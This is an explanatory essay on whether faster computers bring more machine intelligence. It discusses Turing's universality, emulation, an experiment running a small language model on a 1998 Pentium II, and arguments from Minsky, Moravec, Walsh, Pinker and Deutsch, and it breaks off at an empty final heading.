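# Does growth in computing power bring growth in intelligence?

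## How one computer can imitate another

A mathematical result from 1936 implies that a computer of quite modest design can do whatever any other computer does, given a suitable program, enough memory and enough time. This gives a reason to doubt a common explanation of progress in machine intelligence. Since the 1940s, computers have become vastly faster and gained far more memory, while programs have become better at things that people regard as signs of intelligence, such as chess and conversation. Many people think the first change caused the second. But if an old machine could already do everything that a new one does, only more slowly, it is hard to say what the new one adds apart from speed.

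How much follows from this depends on what "can do" means, and that in turn depends on a few facts about how computers work.

### Programs, instruction sets and emulation

A program is a list of instructions. The computer's processor carries them out, and its memory holds both the program and the numbers it works on. Turing (1950), who had also proved the 1936 result, compared a digital computer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to a clerk who does sums by following a book of rules. The clerk's paper and rule book correspond to the memory, and the clerk, who looks up each rule and applies it, corresponds to the processor.

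Each instruction is very simple. In Turing's example, the ten-digit number 6809430217 is an instruction to add the number in memory position 6809 to the number in position 4302. The last two digits stand for the kind of operation. Other instructions make the processor jump to a different place in the list, sometimes only if a certain position contains zero, and these jumps let a short program repeat the same steps many times. Since instructions are numbers in memory, one program can read another as data, and imitation depends on this.

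A processor's instruction set is the list of operations it can carry out directly, and it differs from machine to machine. Turing mentioned computers that could multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single operation, and others whose operations were all as simple as "Write down 0".

Suppose that one machine has a multiply instruction and another has none. The first computes 7 × 6 in one instruction. The second can only put a number in a memory position, add, subtract and jump, but a programmer can still get the product out of it:

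1. Put 0 in the position for the total, and 6 in the position for the count.
2. Add 7 to the total.
3. Subtract 1 from the count.
4. If the count is not 0, go back to step 2.

The total goes through 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42, and then the count reaches 0 and the program stops. The program runs two instructions to set up and three more for each of the six rounds, so it takes 20 instructions to get the same answer the other machine got with one.

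On the same hardware, the number of steps the imitation takes depends on how good the substitute routine is. Adding a number to itself doubles it, so a better programmer would compute 7 × 6 with three additions (7 + 7 = 14, 14 + 14 = 28, 14 + 28 = 42) instead of the six that the first routine used. For 7 × 6,000, the first routine needs 6,000 additions, while doubling needs 18, plus some bookkeeping to work out which of the doubled numbers to add together.

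Emulation applies this trick to a whole machine. One computer runs a program written for another by using its own instructions to carry out each of the other's. The emulator is an ordinary program that sets aside part of the computer's memory as a copy of the imitated machine's memory. It then repeatedly fetches the imitated program's next instruction, looks up what kind it is, and runs a short routine that has the same effect on the copy. If the routines average 20 instructions each and the two processors run at the same clock speed, the program takes about 20 times as long as it would on its own machine. *Limits of Computing*, a set of university course notes, makes the general point that a new hardware instruction doesn't let a computer compute anything new, since older computers can emulate the instruction in software, only more slowly.

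### Universal machines

Turing had reached the general form of this idea fourteen years before his 1950 paper, when there were no electronic computers. He described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, in which a head moves along a paper tape, reading, erasing and printing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Each table makes a different machine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that in modern terms the table is the program. Turing then showed that a machine with the right table can read the table of any other Turing machine and do what that machine would have done. This is a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer if it has a suitable program, enough memory and enough time. The condition about memory comes from the tape, which is finite at any point in a computation but can always be extended.

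In 1950 Turing applied the idea to real computers. He called any device that jumps from one definite state to another a discrete-state machine. His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless somebody stops it with a lever. The wheel has three states, and a small table describes it completely. A person or a digital computer with that table can predict what the wheel will do. Digital computers are also discrete-state machines, but they have far more states. The one then working at Manchester had about 2^165,000. Nobody could write out a table that long, but an emulator can instead work out each next state from the instruction set and the contents of the memory.

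From this Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", different computing tasks do not require different machines, and that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. He then asked whether one particular computer, given adequate storage, sufficient speed and an appropriate program, could do well in the imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

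Turing leaves speed out when he says that digital computers are equivalent, but he brings it back when the machine has to hold a conversation with somebody who is waiting for replies. He wrote of modifying the computer to have enough storage and of increasing its speed, which are both changes to hardware.

It has been proved that a universal Turing machine can imitate every Turing machine, so *Limits of Computing* is partly too cautious when it describes universality as firmly believed but not proved. The unproved part is the Church–Turing thesis (after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church), which holds that a Turing machine can carry out every mechanical, step-by-step method. The thesis matters to the question of whether a brain does something that no computer can do. The theorem is enough for comparing two ordinary digital computers, apart from the limits of finite memory.

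### What grows when computing power grows

"Computing power" refers to several quantities that have grown together but could have grown separately: the number of operations a machine does per second, the size of its memory, and the number of units that work in parallel (at the same time).

The usual measure of computation in AI is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The name comes from the way computers store such numbers, as a whole number and an exponent, so that 0.375 becomes 375 × 10^-3. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines the term a little more broadly, to include assigning a value. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second.

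A supercomputer of the 1990s shows how far the rate can rise without faster processors. *The Performance of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Henry, Fay and colleagues, 1998) describes a machine at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico with over 9,200 Pentium Pro processors, a chip that Intel also sold for servers and workstations. Each could do at most 200 million FLOP/s, so together they could in theory do over 1.8 trillion. A job that kept all of them fully busy for a day would take one of them about 25 years. But this only works for jobs that can be split into pieces. Extra processors don't speed up serial steps, where each needs the result of the one before. Henry and colleagues remarked that some applications are easier to spread across processors than others, and that for some it may not be possible.

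The graphics processing units (GPUs) on which most AI now runs use the same approach within a single chip. A GPU can perform many calculations at the same time, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. So a reported thousandfold increase in the power of AI hardware could come from faster steps, more steps at once, or both.

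A modern AI model is a program together with a large collection of parameters, numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training finds those numbers by feeding the model large amounts of data and adjusting the parameters to fit. USCC describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Running the model, which specialists call inference, uses the finished parameters to produce an answer. Training and running are both done by programs, so universality applies to both. But a person who says that an old computer "can run" a modern model usually means only inference, with parameters that much larger machines found earlier.

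### Able at all, and able in time

Calling a computer "more intelligent" can mean that it can do something it could not do before, however long it takes, or that it can do the thing within a given time, such as before the interrogator gives up or the chess clock runs out. The machine without a multiply instruction is exactly as good at multiplication as the machine with one in the first sense, but worse in the second. If the answer is due within five instructions, it cannot multiply 7 by 6 by repeated addition.

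In an April 2000 mailing list exchange, Mike Linksvayer asked why an intelligent program on "glacially slow hardware" could not simply be really slow. Billy Brown replied that in theory it could, given enough storage, but that a human-level AI running a million times slower than a human would be useless. At that rate, a remark that takes a person one second would take eleven and a half days. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, answered that such a program would be very useful, among other reasons because it could run much faster on the next year's hardware and its makers would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence. He and Brown disagreed about how useful the slow machine would be, not about what it could compute.

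### An old machine for comparison

All the worked examples below use the same old computer, a PC with a 350 MHz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. EXO Labs, a group formed by researchers and engineers from Oxford University, bought the machine on eBay for £118.88 and got a small language model to write stories on it, as EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes. The clock speed comes from TechSpot's report of the experiment.

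At 350 MHz, a processor's clock ticks 350 million times per second. Henry and colleagues found that the Pentium Pro can finish at most one floating-point result per tick, and they thought that many of their observations would extend to its close successor, the Pentium II. The June 1999 TOP500 list of supercomputers gives the Sandia machine 9,472 processors at 333 MHz and a theoretical peak of 3,154 billion FLOP/s, which also works out to one FLOP per tick for each processor. At that rate, the reference Pentium II does at most 3.5 × 10^8 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per day.

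This is a ceiling, and real programs often run far below it. When Henry and colleagues multiplied two long lists of numbers on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, they got 4 or 5 million FLOP/s instead of 200 million, mostly because moving the numbers in and out of memory was too slow. The EXO Labs results suggest a similar gap. A model with 15 million parameters produced 1.03 tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the old PC was doing about 31 million FLOP/s, less than a tenth of its ceiling. A much smaller model, with 260,000 parameters, ran at 39 tokens per second. A model with a billion parameters does not fit in the PC's memory, so EXO Labs could only estimate its speed, at one token in a little under two minutes.

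EXO Labs did this by translating a program into the Pentium II's own instructions rather than by emulating a modern computer. The program was about 700 lines in the programming language C, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had written to run models with the design of Meta's Llama 2. EXO Labs made some changes and translated the code with a 26-year-old compiler. A compiler translates a program once, before it runs, whereas an emulator has to look up each instruction as it comes. Recompiling is therefore usually the more efficient way to run a new program on an old machine when the source code is available. EXO Labs copied the parameters from a current laptop over a network cable.

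This PC's 128 megabytes of memory is 2^30 bits, or about 1.07 × 10^9, which is almost exactly the storage capacity Turing had in mind. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. Intel released the 350 MHz Pentium II in 1998. By then an ordinary home computer could have the storage Turing specified, but nobody had written the program. Whether such a computer was already fast enough is disputed.

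### The argument and the positions around it

The equivalence argument is that, since old hardware can run any new program slowly, better hardware adds speed but no intelligence.

Some people accept the conclusion and hold that computers do not get smarter by getting faster, as *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (Mind Matters, 2021) maintains. Others hold that growth in computing produces machine intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec writes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil takes a milder view in *One Half an Argument* (Edge), where he says that enough hardware is necessary but does not by itself produce intelligence. Still others hold that no sequential computer could run a human mind at any speed. They can draw on the philosopher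 Chris Eliasmith's claim, in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, that what a mind does and how it is built cannot be separated as easily as people assume when they call machines equivalent.

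## The view that faster hardware adds speed and nothing else

In full, the equivalence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An old machine can run any program that a new machine can run, given enough time and memory.
2. How intelligent a machine is depends on what it computes, not on how fast it computes it.
3. So a new machine can be no more intelligent than an old one could be.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2. Suppose the most intelligent thing a new machine can do is run a certain program. By step 1, the 1998 Pentium II can run that program too, given enough memory and time. By step 2, the Pentium II is then exactly as intelligent as the new machine, even if it takes a century to produce each answer. The same reasoning works for any program, so the old machine can reach any level of intelligence that the new one can.

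Step 1 is close to a theorem, and the main reservation about it concerns memory. Step 2 is a claim about what intelligence is, and anyone who thinks intelligence includes answering in time will reject it.

### What follows from each step

Step 1 alone supports only the weak claim that new hardware makes nothing new possible in principle. The same is true of a weather service's computer, since a person with pencil and paper could work out next week's weather from the same equations, though too late for the forecast to be useful. Nobody concludes from this that computers have done nothing for forecasting. Step 2 adds the premise needed to reach a conclusion about intelligence, which is that intelligence, unlike forecasting, doesn't depend on when the answer arrives.

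Even together, steps 1 to 3 don't establish the stronger conclusion people often want, that growth in hardware does not bring intelligence. That conclusion is about what machines actually do as computers improve, which in any given year depends on the programs people have. Step 3 compares the best programs that two machines *could* run, including programs that nobody has written.

For example, step 3 was already true of the Pentium II that EXO Labs bought. In 1998 it could have run the story-writing model with 15 million parameters, but nobody had those parameters until 25 years later.

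So the stronger conclusion needs a further premise:

4. The right program is already at hand.

If premise 4 is true, the owner of an old machine can load the program today, and a new machine will only run it faster. The argument would also work with the weaker premise that people will find the right program just as soon whether or not hardware improves. But if faster machines help people find better programs, then growth in hardware does bring intelligence, even though steps 1 to 3 remain true.

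The software engineer Keith Wiley unintentionally shows how much the argument depends on premise 4. In *How Smart Can an Apple IIe Be?*, Wiley (2008) imagines a time traveller from thirty years in the future who programs a 2008 computer to act like an insect. The onlookers realise that they could have typed the same program on the same keyboard. The story is persuasive because the visitor already has the program, but it doesn't show whether people needed the computers of 2038 to find it. Wiley expects them to find it by working out how animal brains process information, so on his account the delay is due to unfinished science, not slow machines.

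Most people who hold the view, like Wiley, claim that we lack the right program because we don't know enough to write it, and that better hardware won't supply the missing knowledge.

### Paper, and what to write on it

Turing said something like this in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk from 1951. He said that people would need larger and larger computers to imitate more and more complicated machines or brains, but not more complicated computers. He admitted that this may sound paradoxical, but explained that a computer has to be programmed to imitate another machine, and that the complexity of the imitated machine goes into the program. The machine without a multiply instruction is a small example, since it needs a longer program and a few more memory positions to multiply, not a new circuit.

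Turing compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a book. A man writing his autobiography needs more paper if he has had an eventful life, and he also has to think harder about what to say. Getting the paper is at worst a technical or financial problem. Knowing what to say is a more fundamental problem, and it gets worse if he has to write about something he knows nothing about, such as family life on Mars. Turing said the programmer's task was like trying to write the Mars book on a desert island, with too little paper and no knowledge of what to put on it.

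Paper stands for storage here. Turing thought the computers of 1951 might already be fast enough to imitate a brain but probably lacked the memory, and he guessed that the job would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. The Manchester computer's 2^165,000 states correspond to 165,000 bits of memory, so a hundred times as much is 16.5 million bits, or about two megabytes. The reference PC has 65 times that. If Turing's guess was anywhere near right, home computers passed it long ago and only the other difficulty was left. He did think people needed more hardware, but he thought getting it was the easier part of the job.

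Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the group that became MIT's AI laboratory, went further. His best-known remark on the subject dates from May 1998, when he spoke at a conference in São Paulo. The neuroscientist Renato Sabbatini accompanied him for three days of press interviews, asked questions of his own, and later pieced the answers together as *Interview with Marvin Minsky*. In it, Minsky says that hardware is not the limiting factor in building an intelligent computer; the problem is that nobody knows what software to use. He thinks a 1 MHz machine would be enough with the right program, since it is probably already faster than the brain. He also guesses that everything a person knows would fit on one 650-megabyte CD-ROM, though he adds that nobody has done an experiment to measure it.

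Minsky's claim is much stronger than the equivalence argument, which would hold even if a 1 MHz machine took a thousand years to produce a simple greeting. He meant a machine that keeps up with a person, so he was making an empirical guess about how little computation intelligence needs. He gave no calculation to support it. A processor that runs a million cycles a second is faster than any one neuron, but the brain has many billions of neurons working at the same time.

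A 1 MHz machine has a 350th of the reference PC's clock speed. If it did as much work per tick, it would take almost six minutes to produce each token with the 15-million-parameter model. Real machines of that speed, such as Wiley's Apple IIe, did much less per tick. This doesn't refute Minsky, who had some other, unknown program in mind, but his program would have to use far less computation than this one, which only writes simple stories.

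Wiley gives a reason to expect that intelligent programs could need less computing than brains use. Evolution can't go back and correct early flaws. The human retina, for example, has nerves in front of the cells that detect light, and no series of small useful changes would turn it around. Wiley thinks brains are full of similar accidents, so they run poor algorithms very well. If so, estimates based on the number of neurons greatly overstate the computing needed for intelligence, though he declines to say by how much.

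Wiley also thinks that programs had already fallen behind hardware by 2008. He estimated that his desktop computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), compared with Moravec's estimate of 100 for an insect, yet he thought nobody could have programmed it to behave like a housefly. But this argument depends heavily on which estimate for an insect one uses. Wiley himself derives a figure of 100,000 MIPS from a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which would make his computer ten times too slow.

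Minsky was also unimpressed by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He told Sabbatini that it played chess faster than the first chess programs but not in a different way, and he did not regard it as truly intelligent. Anyone who accepts step 2 has to judge Deep Blue this way, because on that view extra speed can't make a machine more intelligent if its method is the same, even if the speed is what wins the match.

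### Dogs and Einsteins

Another way to argue for the view is to imagine a mind that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged. The AI researcher Toby Walsh does this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he argues against the idea that machine intelligence will one day start to grow exponentially by redesigning itself. Some proponents of that idea point out that silicon is faster than brain tissue and that its advantage doubles about every two years. Walsh replies that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on many other things, including years of experience and training, and that it isn't clear that a higher clock speed can replace them.

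The example is convincing because a dog's mind running a thousand times faster would still lack whatever it lacks at normal speed. But people have also used larger machines to run different programs, as Walsh acknowledges. Although he denies that speed is enough, he writes that the growth in computing has helped AI, because systems now learn from more data and learn more quickly, and that faster computers will certainly help people to build artificial intelligence. He attributes the recent gains in speech recognition and computer vision largely to bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, both of which need more processing power. In 2016 he expected superhuman machine intelligence in 30 or 40 years.

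Walsh adapted the dog example from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who held the opposing view. In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. A person can consistently think that speed won't make a dog clever and that the hardware trend will lead to superhuman machines, as long as people use the hardware for something other than running the same mind faster.

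Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Pinker explained this kind of remark in June 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) imagined a machine that simulates Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, but runs a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. He thought almost anyone would call this machine superintelligent.

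Pinker was skeptical, answering that brilliance is a system that does particular things in particular ways, not a general power that people can scale up by running it faster. In many areas Einstein was not brilliant at all. In the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save mankind, and if he had thought faster, he would have given the same impractical advice in seconds.

Pinker conceded that raw speed makes new kinds of computation possible, but argued that multiplying speed by a constant helps very little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially, as he thinks the number of possible scientific theories must. Suppose it takes *n* yes-or-no choices to specify a theory, so there are 2^*n* theories to try. If a machine can try every theory with 50 choices in a year, a machine a thousand times faster can try every theory with 60 choices in the same time, because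 2^10 is about a thousand. If the true theory takes 100 choices, the faster machine still needs about a trillion years. Scientists succeed because they search only the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and Pinker says this depends on the quality of the intelligence as well as its speed. They also have to wait for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

Aaronson objected that Pinker had changed the example. The simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and is also faster. This seems right to me about the search, but it does not refute Pinker's point about experiments.

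A thousandfold speed-up greatly helps a program that thinks like Einstein but barely helps one that tries every theory in turn.

Pinker and Walsh both claim that speed achieves little without the right program. Neither relies on universality, and a person who thinks hardware has driven most of the progress in AI can agree with their claim.

### Why the same premise can show that computers think

Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, bases his argument on universality in *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?*, written for general readers in Mind Matters. He reasons that every computer, including any future one that uses light or DNA, will be a physical device, and that a Turing machine can model anything physical. He concludes that because Turing machines are stupid, a faster computer is as stupid as a slow one.

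The argument depends largely on the meaning of "stupid". Holloway uses what he calls the Lovelace test, which counts a system as smart if it can produce output that is unexpected even to someone who fully knows its components and how they interact. He thinks people can always completely understand how a Turing machine operates, so no Turing machine passes. On this view, every computer fails the test regardless of speed, and comparing old and new hardware shows no difference in intelligence.

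The definition has two problems. The first is that someone can know all of a machine's rules without knowing what it will do. Turing's 1936 work implies that no mechanical method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In his 1951 talk, he discussed the remark that gives the test its name, Ada Lovelace's statement that Babbage's Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing answered that people can give a machine orders without knowing the consequences, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. He was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated.

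The other problem is that Holloway's argument also applies to the brain. If a Turing machine can model everything physical, and nothing that a Turing machine can model is smart, then a purely physical brain isn't smart either. To count people as smart, Holloway has to hold that human intelligence is not wholly physical, which facts about processors can't support.

Turing also started from universality but reached the opposite conclusion. He said in 1951 that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, then any digital computer does, with some reservations. A digital computer can imitate any machine of a very wide class, so if one machine in that class is a brain, a computer that imitates it will also be a brain. If human brains are machines of this sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a human brain. This argument assumes that the brain's behaviour can in principle be calculated,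 which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on the basis of quantum mechanics, and that the computer has enough storage and speed. Turing listed these as assumptions that people could reasonably challenge.

The equivalence argument uses universality to compare an old computer with a new one, while Turing used it to compare a computer with a brain. The two uses are compatible because universality makes machines equal in what they can compute but leaves open whether any of them is intelligent. If Turing was right that brains are machines of the relevant kind, then the brain and both computers can perform the same computations. If Holloway is right that nothing mechanical is smart, then the two computers can still perform the same computations, but neither is smart. In both cases, the new computer has no advantage in principle over the old one.

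This is a problem for anyone who uses the equivalence argument to play down modern AI. If a modern machine does something that looks intelligent, steps 1 and 2 give no reason to deny that it is intelligent. They imply that a Pentium II could have been just as intelligent. To use the equivalence to deny the modern machine's intelligence, somebody has to show separately that the Pentium II could never have been intelligent, and by step 2 its slowness is no evidence of that.

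In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible. By AGI he means a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people. His argument is that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can in principle emulate anything the laws of physics require physical objects, including brains, to do. But he also says that the field had made no progress in six decades, and he doesn't blame hardware. He thinks the field lacks a philosophical theory of how people create new explanations.

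He wrote this in 2012, before large language models. He had already excluded chatbots and game-playing programs from what he meant by AGI, so he could reply that their later success is irrelevant. A reader who includes them will find the claim of no progress badly out of date.

Deutsch even thinks that a single idea might be enough. He argues that because humans have general intelligence and apes don't, the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA must contain the information for how to achieve it. This is weaker evidence for a missing idea than it looks, because a small genetic difference could also produce a larger brain of much the same kind, in which case the difference in intelligence would be partly due to hardware.

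### Equal in principle, unequal in fact

Deutsch applies universality to people as well as computers. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that human brains can run any program that any other computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He concludes that AGIs cannot be to us as we are to ants. Somebody might object that an AGI or an alien could have special hardware for concepts we can't grasp, but Deutsch answers that such hardware could only be another computer. For example, a part of the brain that does mathematical insight affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and chemicals could replace it, much as a program can make up for a missing multiply instruction.

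He accepts some surprising consequences. He guesses that a human mind could be transferred into an ape's brain by intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks this would be highly immoral. The ape has far less memory, but people never use all of theirs at once. Someone holding a conversation, for example, isn't using their knowledge of how to play the piano. So Walsh's dog might be able to play chess after all, if it had a big enough brain and somebody could install the program.

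The direct reply to Deutsch is that no actual mind is universal in the strict sense, because a skull has a fixed size, whereas a Turing machine can always be given more tape. A mind with little memory may never hold together all the parts of an idea that a larger mind takes in at once. It could still work through the idea step by step on paper, like Turing's clerk with the book of rules, but it could produce the correct symbols without understanding them, so its shortage of memory would have the same effect as an inability to understand.

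Patel cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level and could not do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asked Deutsch whether such people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that a problem affecting so many people must be one of software, not hardware. By software he means the ideas and habits that people have picked up, and he thinks they could in principle learn others. Patel found this hard to believe, partly because identical twins who grow up in different families have similar IQs. But even if Deutsch is right, people with the same universal hardware still differ enormously in what they can do at the moment.

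Deutsch replies that people can add to both their speed and their memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it, or its technology, to think just as fast. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a human brain easily or without limit. But Deutsch mainly wants to distinguish a lack of time and memory from a lack of computational capacity. For example, no computer could ever have enough memory or time to simulate the whole universe, but he regards this as a different kind of limit from being unable to run the program at all.

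Deutsch's answer holds up well as a claim about what is possible in principle. It gives much less support to the view that better hardware adds nothing, because it relies on better hardware to make the two minds equal. Until people get the extra speed and memory, an AGI that already has them can finish thoughts that people can't. Similarly, a Pentium II could match a modern data centre if it were given as much memory and equally fast processors, but those upgrades would turn it into a modern data centre.

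## The view that more computing produces more intelligence

The equivalence argument compares two machines that run the same program. People who think that growth in computing produces intelligence can accept that comparison, because their claim is about how we get programs. They deny premise 4, that we already have the right program. Nobody knows how to write by hand a program that converses well, but people know how to make a computer search for one, and a faster computer gets further in the search.

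### Finding a program and running it

Finding an answer can take much more computing than using it. In 1950, Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Trying 51, then 52, and so on takes 31 tries to reach the answer, 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 × 9 = 81), while checking an answer that is already known takes one.

Training a model is also a search, but it uses the error from each try to choose the next one. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter, *w*. The training data consist of one example, in which the input is 2 and the right output is 6.

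1. Propose a value for the parameter, say *w* = 1.
2. Run the model and measure the error. The output is 2, which is 4 too low.
3. Adjust the parameter in the direction that shrinks the error. If the rule is to add 0.4 for each unit of shortfall, *w* becomes 2.6.
4. Go back to step 2.

The error falls from 4 to 0.8, then 0.16, then 0.032, as *w* approaches 3. The programmer supplied an example and a rule for adjusting *w*, and the computer found "multiply by three". The story-writing model on the reference PC has 15 million parameters, too many for any programmer to choose by hand. Its training worked in the same way, except that the model predicted the next token instead of calculating a product.

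Training repeats the loop a huge number of times, and each round includes running the model. Using the finished model only requires running it, without measuring errors or adjusting parameters. The parameters are numbers, so anyone can copy them to a weaker machine. Moravec described this arrangement in 1998. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, to process large training sets and condense the results into efficient programs. The makers would then copy these programs into vast numbers of robots with modest processors. EXO Labs did the same thing on a small scale with the Pentium II.

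Training is also a program, so in principle the Pentium II could have done it with enough memory and a very long time. But no computer can run the trained model until the training has been completed.

### Turing's child machine

Turing came to a similar idea after estimating how long people would take to write a program for the imitation game, because he wanted a faster method. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away. That comes to about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, close to the storage he thought the game needed.

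Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be fairly easy to write. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with changes to the machine corresponding to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

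People search for a good child machine, and each child machine searches for behaviour that satisfies its teacher. Turing saw that the second search could be very slow if the teacher only gave rewards and punishments, because their number would limit how much the machine could learn. He suggested also giving it orders in a symbolic language. Training a language model avoids the problem because every token of ordinary text supplies a correction without a teacher.

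Turing thought the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough for his proposal, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He also assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Developers now train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so his method, at least in the form that has worked so far, needs much more computation than he expected.

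### Moravec's case from the history of AI

In 1998, the same year Minsky said that a 1 MHz machine would be enough, Moravec argued that AI had progressed slowly because its computers were not powerful enough. He drew on thirty years of computer vision. A program can follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS.

More power also changed the kind of program that worked best. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were hand-crafted for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, programs could weigh many possibilities using many parameters, which learning methods adjusted better than overworked programmers could. For example, at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, new ones could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

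Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, argues that AI's disappointing progress between 1960 and 1990 does not count against this view, because AI researchers did not benefit from the growth in computing power. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold over those years, but individual AI programs went on running at about 1 MIPS because researchers had to buy cheaper and cheaper machines, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a program running on a 50 MIPS computer took five weeks to prove an algebraic conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

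This timing is weak evidence by itself, because researchers also had better statistical methods and more data in the 1990s. Chess provides a better comparison, because chess programmers kept their access to large computers throughout the stall. Computer companies lent them their best machines for the prestige, and chess programs kept improving, from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. However, chess suits fast search unusually well, and Moravec credits a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine.

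### From the retina to the brain

Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs do.

- The retina makes about a million detections per image and handles about ten images per second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
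- Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions per second. A program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the match was nearly equal. But he gave no independent reason for that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

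The step from retina to brain is also doubtful. Moravec scaled by size, but by his own figures the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion versus 100 million). Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate, and Deep Blue would then have had three times the power of Kasparov's whole brain. Moravec's estimate also assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He thought simulating each neuron would probably take more computing power.

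He used the estimate to predict that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He also thought that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling every year, a pace that would have taken PCs from 100 MIPS in 1997 to 100 million by about 2017. Growth has been slower. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, puts the long-run rise in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times per year. At that rate, PCs would reach 100 million MIPS in 2031 if we start from the 1997 PC, or in 2028 if we start from the 500 MIPS that AI programs had in 1998. The hardware forecast therefore looks roughly right, although this is a projection from a trend, and MIPS is an awkward unit for chips that do thousands of operations at once.

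Moravec was further off about money. He thought that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when real humans were plentiful, so AI would not arrive until machines became cheap. But companies did not wait, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the last decade investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year, and the computation in the largest training runs by a factor of about 4. Moravec's own remark about factory computers explains why this can be profitable: a company trains a model once and then runs any number of copies.

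Enough hardware doesn't guarantee humanlike machines, and they have not arrived as soon as the hardware did. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI system has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs, yet they still treat human-level general intelligence as a goal that developers may or may not reach within the next decade.

### Where the programs come from

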